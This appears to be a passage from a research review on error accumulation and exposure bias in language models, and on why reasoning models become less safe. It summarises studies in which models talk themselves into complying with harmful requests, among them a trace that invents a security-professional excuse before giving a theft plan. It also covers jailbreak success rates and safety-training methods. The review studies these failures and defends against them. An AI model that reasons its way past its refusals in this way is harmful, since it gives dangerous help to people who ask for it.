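*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) showed that irrelevant text can cause failures of this kind without any earlier mistake. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers, and flag the record if it had appeared before. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the counter was never wrong. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs and was wrong on 63% of lines. The accuracy of the additions did not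 clearly change.

In another test, Serval raised one counter value in the model's history by 10. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number and never returned to the right one. When he added a reminder of the true count before every later record, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps.

Copying a wrong count is not quite self-conditioning. A model that writes 111 instead of 101 and continues with 112 and 113 has made one mistake and then counted correctly, and the later turns would count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' measure. The failures with irrelevant text matter more for Sinha and colleagues' claim, because those failures show that a decline over a long run need not come from earlier mistakes. Serval also found that errors in flagging repeated records became more common late in a run even when the history was free of errors. On one machine, there were 3 errors in 2,682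 steps taken before step 200 of a run, and 5 in 385 steps taken after it. These counts are small, though, and some of the late repeats were harder to spot because the original record was further back.

The core of the original claim still holds. Sinha and colleagues changed only whether the earlier replies were correct, so neither length nor clutter can explain the difference between their conditions. But we still don't know how much of the decline in unedited runs comes from self-conditioning. Serval tested only one task and, for these results, one small model.

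### Must small errors ruin a long output?

A well-known argument says they must. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token is wrong with probability $e$, the probability that all $n$ tokens are right is

$$(1-e)^n,$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. With $e = 0.001$, an output of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

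The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that errors are independent and cannot be repaired. Sinha and colleagues use the same assumptions to argue, more optimistically, that a small gain in accuracy on short tasks can be a large one on long tasks. If a model completes each step with probability $p$, its chance of success drops to one half after about $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% extends this from 69 steps to 693. In their tests, GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Under the formula, that would require fewer than one error in 9,700 additions.

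A toy calculation shows how much depends on the assumptions. Each row has the same average error rate of 0.001 per token.

| Assumption | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and permanent | 82% | 14% | 0.005% |
| All errors fall on one prompt in ten | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Only one token in 20 matters | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| The model repairs an error with probability 0.05 at each later token | 98% | 98% | 98% |

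*Chance that the output is correct at the end*

In the second row, errors are correlated. The model has an error rate of 0.01 on the tenth of prompts that confuse it and makes no errors on the rest. Long outputs fail on the confusing prompts but no others, so the average chance of success stops falling.

The third row reflects a point from *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025). They report that only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. This slows the decay but does not end it, unless the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. They also note that a model's errors often differ between attempts, so a majority vote can remove many of them. But voting gave only a marginal gain in the running-sum task.

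For the last row, let $g_t$ be the probability that the text is on the right track after $t$ tokens, and let $r$ be the chance of repair at each token. Then

$$g_{t+1} = (1-e)\,g_t + r\,(1-g_t), \qquad g_t \to \frac{r}{e+r}.$$

With $r = 0.05$ the limit is 98%, however long the text becomes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a recent formal version of the pessimistic argument, assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which rules out this result. The assumption is reasonable if the output must match a reference text, but not if only the final answer of a reasoning trace counts.

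Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it cannot lower the chance of a flawless run. Something else must therefore have caused the early mistakes that ended Qwen3-32B's flawless runs within 15 turns. Self-conditioning does harm by making recovery less likely. In the calculation above, if it reduced $r$ from 0.05 to 0.001, the limit would fall from 98% to 50%.

Accuracy can also be lower than the formula predicts. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then collapsed faster than independent errors would explain. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses an arithmetic test in which accuracy fell from 59% with three-digit numbers to 4% with four-digit numbers, a steeper drop than any single error rate would produce.

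Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, therefore use the formula as a baseline. If a coding agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four in 41% of attempts. If it does so in only 10%, something other than the number of steps is lowering its success rate. They cite the ChainSWE benchmark, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each repair from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Faulty code makes the next repair harder for anyone, so exposure bias may not be the cause of this gap.

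In *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026), a test of building 3D simulations in code, the stronger models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also did worse as the number of steps rose. The benchmark does not separate the possible causes of this decline.

### What thinking mode might change

Reasoning models have usually been trained on their own rollouts, which include mistakes, and rewarded for reaching the right answer despite them. If exposure bias causes self-conditioning, this training should reduce self-conditioning, and the running-sum result fits that prediction well. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may steer a model toward succeeding at the task rather than producing the most likely continuation of the text.

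The researchers also suggest that the models may have ignored the bad replies rather than recovered from them. In their tests, the conversation history did not include old reasoning traces, and the new traces did not refer back to earlier answers. Models without thinking also did better when the researchers removed older turns from the context.

The experiment also did not compare models trained on their own rollouts with models trained only on fixed text. The same Qwen3 models showed self-conditioning when thinking was turned off, so their training alone did not prevent it. This is consistent with exposure bias if the models had practised recovery only in thinking mode, but the experiment did not test that. Extra reasoning steps alone did not prevent self-conditioning either, since Gemma3 models still showed it when they wrote out their reasoning. Unlike the Qwen3 models, though, their context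 included flawed reasoning from earlier turns.

Thinking does not always help. In Nam and colleagues' tests, wrong answers in the context lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy even though it could use up to 2,048 thinking tokens. They also trained small models with reinforcement learning, with and without planted mistakes in the training prompts. After three wrong replies, Qwen3-4B averaged 46% on social reasoning before this training, 47% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 65% after training with planted mistakes. Neither version helped on logical reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning is also on-policy, but its rollouts here began from clean questions, so they never included a conversation with three wrong replies. This suggests that on-policy training helps mainly in the kinds of states its rollouts reach.

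A mistake in the current trace is harder to avoid than an old reply, because the model has to continue directly from it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' traces, and every model except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. On a set of maths problems, two ordinary models with about 70 billion parameters recovered roughly as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Models can therefore recover to some extent without specialised reasoning training, and R1's advantage may come partly from its much larger size.

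*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) supports the exposure-bias account more directly. The model became better at recovering from misleading early reasoning when reinforcement learning started from partial solutions that had led it to wrong answers.

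## Which reasoning states does short safety training leave out?

Short safety demonstrations contain few of the states that a model reaches while reasoning at length about a harmful request. A two-sentence refusal has no prefix in which the model has already written a page working out how to comply. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that models become less safe when they reason, as the exposure-bias account predicts. But some of these failures begin within the first few dozen tokens, which the account does not predict, and OpenAI's reasoning models became harder to attack when they reasoned for longer.

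### Refusal as an imitation problem

The terms of imitation learning have natural counterparts in safety training.

| Term | In the racing game | In safety training |
|---|---|---|
| State | The kart's position on the track | The request plus the trace so far |
| Expert | A human player | A person or model that would continue the trace safely |
| Mistake | Steering towards the edge | A sentence that makes a harmful response more likely |
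| Recovery | Steering back | A later sentence that leads to a refusal or a harmless answer |
| Cost | Falling off | A harmful answer or, by a stricter standard, harmful content anywhere in the response |

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) asked s1.1-7B, a small open reasoning model, for a strategy to steal credit card data from a shop's customers. In its reasoning trace, the model wrote that this is a serious crime. It then wrote that the user might be a security professional testing defences, although nothing in the request suggested this, and went on to give a plan for the theft. An expert taking over just after that mistaken assumption would write that the user has mentioned no such job, and refuse. Demonstrations of immediate refusal cannot teach this correction, because they don't contain the assumption that needs correcting.

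The comparison fits badly in other respects, because a player can show the correct steering at any point on the track but nobody can say what the correct next thought is. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) started a distilled 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning with different sentences for the same request about identity theft. When the trace opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the model complied almost every time, averaging 0.98 out of 1 over 15 completions. When it opened by saying that someone was asking how to do this, the score was 0. No human labeller would have marked the first of these openings as the dangerous one. Scoring larger pieces of the trace does not solve the problem either. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) notes that a single score for a whole reasoning segment may miss an unsafe idea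 inside it.

It is possible to measure the effect of a thought instead of judging its content. Let $h_\pi(s)$ be the probability of a harmful response when the model $\pi$ continues from state $s$. The harm that a sentence $z$ adds is then

$$\Delta(z \mid s) = h_\pi(s, z) - h_\pi(s),$$

which researchers can estimate by letting the model finish many times with and without the sentence. This is not the $u$ of DAgger's guarantee, because $u$ assumes that the expert continues after the mistake. A careful expert would refuse after either opening about identity theft, so $u$ is close to zero, while $\Delta$ is large for at least one of them. The mistake is recoverable, but the model does not recover from it. On-policy training has most to offer in cases like this.

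Attackers pose another difficulty because DAgger's bound applies to the average over a fixed distribution of starting points, while an attacker looks for the worst one and can try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is about 72%.

Finally, a model can reread its trace and change course, unlike a kart that has left the track. *ReasoningShield* (2025), which tests tools for detecting unsafe traces, notes that unsafe intermediate steps may precede a safe conclusion. But rereading does not guarantee recovery. In more than 85% of the cases in which Yong and Bach's models reasoned their way into complying, the trace had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) found that models are also easily swayed by flawed reasoning that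 someone else inserts into their trace.

### Another author's style, or too short

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) uses "exposure bias" for the train-test mismatch of off-policy distillation in general. With safety demonstrations, the term can cover two different problems. The demonstrations may be in another author's style, so that even their first 20 tokens are unlike anything the model would write. Or they may be shorter than the model's traces and end before the model would reach its difficult states. Demonstrations that the model writes itself match its style but can still be too short, while longer ones from a different model fix the length but not the difference in style.

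Some evidence suggests that style matters. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained models on STAR-1, a set of safety demonstrations distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They then tested the models on adversarial questions from AttaQ and used a reward model to score the responses from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating R1, gained 0.39 on average. Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture and different training data, gained 0.02. Granite started with the higher score and finished with the lower one, so its smaller gain was not due to a lack of room for improvement. The distilled model also assigned higher probabilities to the STAR-1 text, which suggests that the style was more familiar to it. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only two models and they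 differ in many ways.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closer to separating style from states. It compares three methods on five model configurations:

- SafeChain trains on demonstrations from an external teacher.
- ThinkSafe trains on fixed demonstrations that the student wrote.
- OPSA trains on the student's current rollouts, with a teacher's probabilities for each token.

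Average safety and average reasoning ability both improved from SafeChain to ThinkSafe and again from ThinkSafe to OPSA, which scored 4 points higher than ThinkSafe on composite safety. The first improvement would be expected if training on another author's style does harm. The second is consistent with fixed states also doing harm, but some of the gain may come from OPSA's use of a teacher's token-by-token feedback in place of the imitation loss. Neither comparison isolates the effect of demonstration length.

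Suppose all safety demonstrations end by token 300 and the model's traces run to 8,000 tokens. Then 7,700 positions in each trace, or 96%, lie beyond the end of every demonstration. Traces of 8,000 tokens are on the long side for harmful requests. In the test set of *ReasoningShield*, unsafe traces ranged from very short to more than 3,000 tokens, and a substantial share exceeded 500. Demonstrations of 300 tokens would leave 90% of a 3,000-token trace uncovered, and 40% of a 500-token one.

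These percentages do not prove that the model is unsafe beyond token 300. The model may apply what it learned from short examples to long traces, just as it can continue a conversation longer than any in its safety data. Most traces may also end before that point. If the model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests by token 300 and reasons for 8,000 tokens about each of the other five, 56% of its tokens are in positions that safety training didn't cover. But even if all five long traces ended in harm, the harmful-response rate would be only 5%.

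The content of a safety demonstration seems to matter more than its length, at least within the range of lengths tested in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). In that study, short reasoning and reasoning that followed a fixed template made models about as safe as more elaborate reasoning did. The longer traces mostly added further interpretations of what the user might want, which rarely changed the verdict. However, training on answers with no reasoning either failed to improve safety or damaged reasoning.

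### Models with thinking on and off

Some models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so the two modes can be compared while the parameters stay the same. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 in AttaQ's deception category with thinking off and 0.71 with thinking on. The model had not lost the ability to respond safely, since the same network did so when it answered directly. This is good evidence that reasoning contributes to the problem, but it doesn't show that exposure bias is the cause, because the same result would appear if the trace made the model less safe for some other reason.

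A second comparison shows a much larger gap but is harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size and architecture. The reasoning model scored 0.35 for safety on deception, and the chat model scored 0.91. The scores were 0.37 and 0.90 on harmful information, and 0.52 and 0.89 on explicit content. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain that the reasoning model was built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the chat model, and then trained on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. Its developers documented no safety training for it. The gap therefore does not show that training in reasoning destroyed the chat model's safety, because the reasoning model may never have had safety training.

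The distilled model was trained without safety demonstrations, so it had none covering either early or late reasoning states. Its failures are therefore weak evidence of where a set of short demonstrations would stop working.

Jia and colleagues also scored the distilled model's final answers separately from its whole responses, which include the reasoning trace. The whole responses were markedly less safe, so they conclude that unsafe content mostly enters during reasoning. They may be right, but a whole response includes anything harmful in the answer, and the trace adds more text that could be unsafe. A fairer test would compare traces with answers of the same length.

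### Safety by length and position

If exposure bias causes safety failures, they should become more common late in long traces. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested the effect of length by capping the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes. As predicted, attacks on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded less often as the cap fell from 1,024 tokens to a handful, and least often with no reasoning. On WildJailbreak, whose requests use deception to get past safeguards, the success rate was higher and stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32, dropping sharply only when the model had almost no room to reason. Most of the rise in attack success on these requests therefore came within the first 32 tokens, a length that almost any demonstration covers. The longest cap was 1,024 tokens,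 so neither result shows what happens at token 5,000.

Yong and Bach also found that a model can fail without generating thousands of tokens of reasoning. They limited reasoning to 500 tokens and tested models that had learned to reason from mathematics, code or science problems. These models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with less than 5% for the models they were made from.

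Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point at which a model settles on refusing. They generated five traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, then five answers from each trace. The answers agreed with one another much more once the trace was fixed, so the trace influences the decision. They then took 32 requests for which different traces led to different outcomes, cut the traces after each sentence, and let the model finish ten times from every cut. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome was often settled after a sentence or two. In gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome was settled gradually over the whole trace. The distilled model therefore could not have gone wrong at most late positions in these traces.

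Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, locate the failure at the end of the reasoning trace. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse, and applied it to every token of the trace. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the trace, and then fell abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models had little or no such drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often. Switching off a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, reduced the success rate of attacks to below 10%.

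These two findings seem to conflict, even though both studies included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. One suggests that a single sentence can settle the outcome, and the other that the intention to refuse survives until the end. The classifier's training data may explain the conflict. All its examples of refusal came from harmful requests, and its other examples came from ordinary chat, so it may partly detect that the subject is harmful and not only that the model is about to refuse. If so, the high plateau means the model still represents the subject as harmful, even on a path that will end in compliance. The drop at the end is real, but the outcome may have been settled earlier.

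Position in the trace may be the wrong thing to measure. *EOPSA* (2026) had student models continue from safe prefixes written by a teacher and found that longer prefixes made the continuations much safer. If a late position were dangerous in itself, longer prefixes should have made the continuations less safe. The content of the trace so far evidently matters more than its length. This result fits imitation learning theory, which attributes the problem to the state rather than the number of steps, better than it fits the simple claim that long reasoning is unsafe.

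### Rival explanations

Exposure bias is one of several competing explanations for why reasoning models comply with harmful requests. Each leads to a different prediction and a different fix.

| Explanation | Prediction | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training erased refusal | The model is unsafe with thinking off too | Almost any renewed safety training |
| Reasoning training favoured compliance | The model leans towards complying before the trace begins | Refusals mixed into the reasoning training |
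| The model argues itself into complying | Excuses come before harmful answers, and countering them restores refusal | Practice in rejecting such excuses |
| Other content dilutes the safety reasoning | Few safety remarks in a long trace mean more harm | Fuller or repeated safety checks |
| Refusal is lost between trace and answer | The trace recognises harm but the answer ignores it | Training at the end of the trace |
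| Exposure bias | At equal length, unfamiliar self-written prefixes lead to more harm than familiar ones | Training on the model's own traces |

Strict erasure is unlikely, at least for a model's knowledge of what is harmful. When Yong and Bach asked reasoning models to classify the StrongREJECT requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this knowledge separately from the decision to act on it. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The harmful-response rate rose from 10% to 20% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 25% in the 7-billion-parameter model. A classifier reading the models' activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but a second classifier could no longer predict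 whether the model would refuse any better than by always guessing the more common outcome.

Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a failure of decision, not of perception. Another possibility is that the decision happens later. A chat model has to decide before its first word, but a reasoning model can decide during the trace, which would leave less of the decision to detect beforehand. The effect also did not appear in every case. The researchers' criterion was that safety falls while reasoning ability holds up. Neither of two training runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model met it, nor did Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B, or the smallest Qwen model when it trained on a different set of maths problems. Reasoning ability fell in some of these cases, so they do not all show that safety survived.

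The case for trained compliance is stronger. Yong and Bach extracted a direction in the activations of s1.1-7B's parent model that separates complying from refusing. At the last token of a harmful prompt, the parent was far towards the refusing side, and s1.1-7B was on the complying side. The model had not yet written anything, so its own text cannot have caused the shift. As few as 1,000 harmless reasoning examples were enough to produce this behavior. Trained compliance explains Qwen3-8B less well, because that model's safety depends on whether thinking is on. It could account for this only if the tendency to comply were tied to thinking mode.

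Yong and Bach argue that the model then persuades itself to comply. Over the course of a trace, sentences such as "maybe the user is just curious" coincided with a weaker internal harm signal and a stronger compliance signal. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal right after such a sentence, the model began refusing again, which is evidence that the weaker signal helps cause the failure. However, these sentences appeared in only 20% to 60% of successful attacks, depending on the model, so the remaining failures need another explanation.

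This account overlaps with exposure bias, because an excuse that the model fails to retract is an example of what imitation learning means by a mistake without recovery. Exposure bias could explain why the model does not retract the excuse, since it never practised doing so, but not why the excuse appears. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data for the usual phrases, including "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and did not find them. They also found that after as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning were added to the training, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests. This suggests that the missing behaviour was easy to restore, as one would expect if training had suppressed refusal rather than destroyed it. As in their other tests, reasoning was limited to 500 tokens, so the result does not establish that the repair lasts through a long trace.

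*RAPO* (2026) offers the dilution account, in which the model treats the safety judgements in a trace as examples and infers from them how to handle the request. One sentence of caution may be enough for a plain request but not for a complex one, particularly when the rest of a long trace is about other things. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect, self-conditioning, in running sums, where the replies already in the context influenced models' later answers. Dilution and exposure bias both predict more failures in longer traces, so a correlation between length and harm is not evidence for one over the other. An experiment could distinguish them by holding the number of safety remarks constant and varying only whether the model or someone else wrote the prefix.

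*First Token Matters* (2026) reports that at the start of the trace, the final layers favour openings such as "Okay" over words of refusal, whether or not the model eventually refuses. Because this happens in both safe and unsafe responses, it cannot by itself explain which requests receive unsafe responses.

### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's models

Longer reasoning can make a model harder to attack, which suggests that reasoning does not always lead models into unfamiliar and unsafe states. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found this effect for many attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. In one test, the model had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer. For most attacks of this kind, the success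 rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few cases it rose at first, possibly because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people try to get forbidden content from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
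| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level clearly improves on the lowest, but the middle levels hardly differ in the number of attempts. An automated attacker that kept rewording harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level, so more reasoning gave little protection against it. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from the wording, for example by asking for a general comparison of privacy tools, and answering such a question may not break any rule.

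These results fit the exposure-bias account if the models had practised safety in the states that their reasoning reaches. Longer reasoning would then help or hurt depending on whether training covered those states. The history of the two models supports this. Zaremba and colleagues did not train them against the attacks in the study, but relied on what the models had learned about OpenAI's policies in earlier safety training. OpenAI says in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them. On a test with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, o1-preview scored 0.84 and the non-reasoning GPT-4o scored 0.22.

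OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method for its o-series in more detail. The developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then put the relevant safety policy into the prompt, have a reasoning model write traces that refer to it, remove the policy from the prompt, and train on the results. These demonstrations should therefore resemble the model's ordinary reasoning in style and length. The last stage is reinforcement learning on the model's current rollouts, with a reward model that is given the policy. According to OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), that model also inherited the company's earlier training in refusing harmful requests. Together, this training covers many more reasoning states than a few thousand short refusals do. The coverage is still incomplete, however, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty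 Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour that survives such training to the base model.

This agreement between training and outcome is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's models differ from the small open ones in size, data and nearly everything else. Zaremba and colleagues did not compare versions with different safety training. In addition, the clearest gains came in arithmetic, where safety policies are irrelevant and the model only had to follow an instruction.

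Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning could also make smaller open models more robust, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. The evidence that reasoning makes models less safe came from the same two families. The amount of safety training cannot by itself explain both findings, so the type of attack must matter too. The standard of success must also matter, because the benefit depended on keeping the reasoning trace hidden. When attackers could access the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently reduced robustness. A longer trace contains more text that could itself be harmful, even if the final answer is safer.

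*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses images to test more directly whether reasoning helps only when training has covered similar cases. The researchers propose that extra computation protects a model more when the elements of an attack resemble its training data. They compared three related models that answer questions about pictures and had received little or no, moderate, or extensive training on manipulated images. An attacker altered an image to force a particular response, and the researchers measured how improbable that response remained, with higher figures meaning greater robustness. After 300 steps of the attack, an instruction to ignore text in the image had raised the figure from 12.4 to 21.1 in the model with the most training. The same instruction made the attack easier in the model with the least training, even though the researchers had begun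 each response with safe text that obeyed the instruction.

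## Can better demonstrations close the gap?

The easiest way to cover more of a model's reasoning states is to keep training by imitation and improve the examples. On standard tests, a thousand good examples can reduce the success rate of attacks from about 60% to below 10%, and the examples can be short. Examples in the model's own words seem to protect its reasoning ability more than its safety. But a fixed set of safe traces contains few states in which the reasoning is already going wrong, and these tests don't measure whether the model can recover from such states.

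### Demonstrations from stronger models

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an early set of safety demonstrations with long reasoning traces. They took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B respond to each one five times. They kept a request only if Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, classified all five responses as safe, and then picked one of the five at random, which left 40,000 examples. Training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on these examples raised its share of safe responses to StrongREJECT from 36% to 53%. When GPT-3.5 wrote the training responses instead, without reasoning traces, the share rose to 95%, but the Qwen model's score on a coding test fell from 39% to 15%. With the SafeChain examples, the coding score was 40%.

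*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu et al., 2025) uses a much smaller set of examples, chosen more strictly. GPT-4o sorted about 41,000 distinct harmful requests into eight categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a trace and an answer for each request, prompted with a written policy for that category. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, relevance to the policy and accuracy of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping a mix of sources and categories. Training on those 1,000 raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's share of safe responses across several safety tests from 45% to 93%. Training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples raised it to 67%, and training on all 40,000 raised it to 71%, so the choice of examples mattered far more than their number.

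Both teams first tested their examples on students that had learned to reason from R1, but the benefits do not carry over reliably to other models. Jia and colleagues had already found that STAR-1 helped an R1-distilled model much more than IBM's Granite. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3 models, and SafeChain made those models much less safe.

| Student | Before | After SafeChain | After STAR-1 |
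|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.6% | 54.6% | 47.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.0% | 46.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% | 41.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 39.0% | 1.3% |

*Harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT*

Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also ended up at about 47% after SafeChain training. These figures are close to that of the 70-billion-parameter teacher, which gave unsafe responses to 45% of StrongREJECT requests in Jiang and colleagues' tests. The students may have learned the teacher's general way of handling such requests, even though the filter had removed its unsafe responses. The filter also removed the requests on which the teacher sometimes failed, so the students saw no examples of how to handle those.

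The table understates what STAR-1 can do. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful responses to only 1% of StrongREJECT requests after training, compared with 48% in the table. They trained all the model's parameters, whereas Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which needs less computing power and trains small added matrices while leaving the original parameters unchanged. The training method may therefore matter as much as the examples, and comparisons under LoRA alone are an unreliable basis for ranking sets of demonstrations.

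### How ThinkSafe works

Lee and colleagues dispense with the stronger teacher. Their method, ThinkSafe, relies on the idea that a model which complies with harmful requests can often still recognise them as harmful. It has four steps:

1. The researchers freeze a copy of the model they want to train.
2. They give the copy SafeChain's requests. Before each harmful one, they insert an instruction that calls the request harmful and tells the copy to refuse. The copy writes a reasoning trace and an answer. It answers harmless requests without any added instruction.
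3. Llama-Guard-3 classifies the responses, and the researchers discard the unsafe ones.
4. They delete the instruction and train the model by teacher forcing to produce the remaining responses.

The guard rejected only 0.35% of Qwen3-4B's responses to harmful requests, so the instruction alone was almost always enough to produce a response that passed. The guard rejected 13% of the responses from the smallest R1-distilled model.

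The theoretical argument for self-written examples is that they change the model as little as possible. Let $\pi_0$ be the frozen model, $S_x$ the set of responses to request $x$ that the guard accepts, and $\alpha(x)$ the probability that $\pi_0$ writes one of them. Removing the rejected responses and rescaling the rest gives a new distribution,

$$\pi_0^+(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\alpha(x)} \quad \text{for } y \in S_x.$$

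The lemma concerns any distribution $r$ that produces only accepted responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}[r \,\|\, \pi_0] = -\log \alpha(x) + \mathrm{KL}[r \,\|\, \pi_0^+].$$

The equation follows from substituting $\alpha(x)\,\pi_0^+$ for $\pi_0$ on the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the same for every $r$, and the second is zero only when $r = \pi_0^+$. Therefore, the distribution closest to the original model that produces only accepted responses is the model's own distribution with the rejected responses removed. Mathematicians call this closest distribution a projection.

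Suppose a model answers a request with a harmful plan 80% of the time, a blunt refusal 18% of the time and an apologetic refusal 2% of the time. Filtering the harmful plans out of its own output leaves 90% blunt and 10% apologetic refusals, a distribution whose divergence from the original is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$. A teacher that always gives the apologetic refusal provides an equally safe target, but its divergence is $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$.

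The lemma applies exactly to ThinkSafe's harmless examples but not to its refusals, because the instruction may change the relative probabilities of different refusals. If the instruction made the two kinds of refusal in the example equally common, the divergence would be about 2.1. Lee and colleagues prove that, on average, ThinkSafe's targets are closer to the original model than a teacher's are if this distortion is smaller than the teacher's total excess.

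They check this indirectly with perplexity. For Qwen3-1.7B before training, ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35. This means the model gave the actual next token a typical probability of 65% in ThinkSafe's data, which it had written itself, and 14% in STAR-1's. Part of this difference may come from how repetitive each dataset is, since predictable text has a low perplexity whoever wrote it.

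Closeness does not guarantee good performance later, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The lemma compares target responses to the training requests, but does not predict how training on a finite sample of them will change the model's work on a maths problem. It also relies entirely on the guard's verdict, so a trace that nearly complies before refusing is as acceptable as one that refuses firmly. Because the lemma concerns whole responses that the original model might write, it does not establish what the trained model would do after an unfamiliar prefix.

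### ThinkSafe's results

On HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests, ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate from 38.21% to 9.63%. The model's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 74.47% to 77.18%.

| Model | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% | 40.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% | 9.6% | 74.5% | 77.2% |
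| Qwen3-32B | 35.7% | 10.5% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.3% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.3% | 27.1% | 67.7% | 67.6% |

More than half of Qwen3-4B's gain in reasoning came from a mathematics contest with only 30 problems, and some other models' reasoning got slightly worse. It is safer to conclude that ThinkSafe preserves reasoning than that it improves it.

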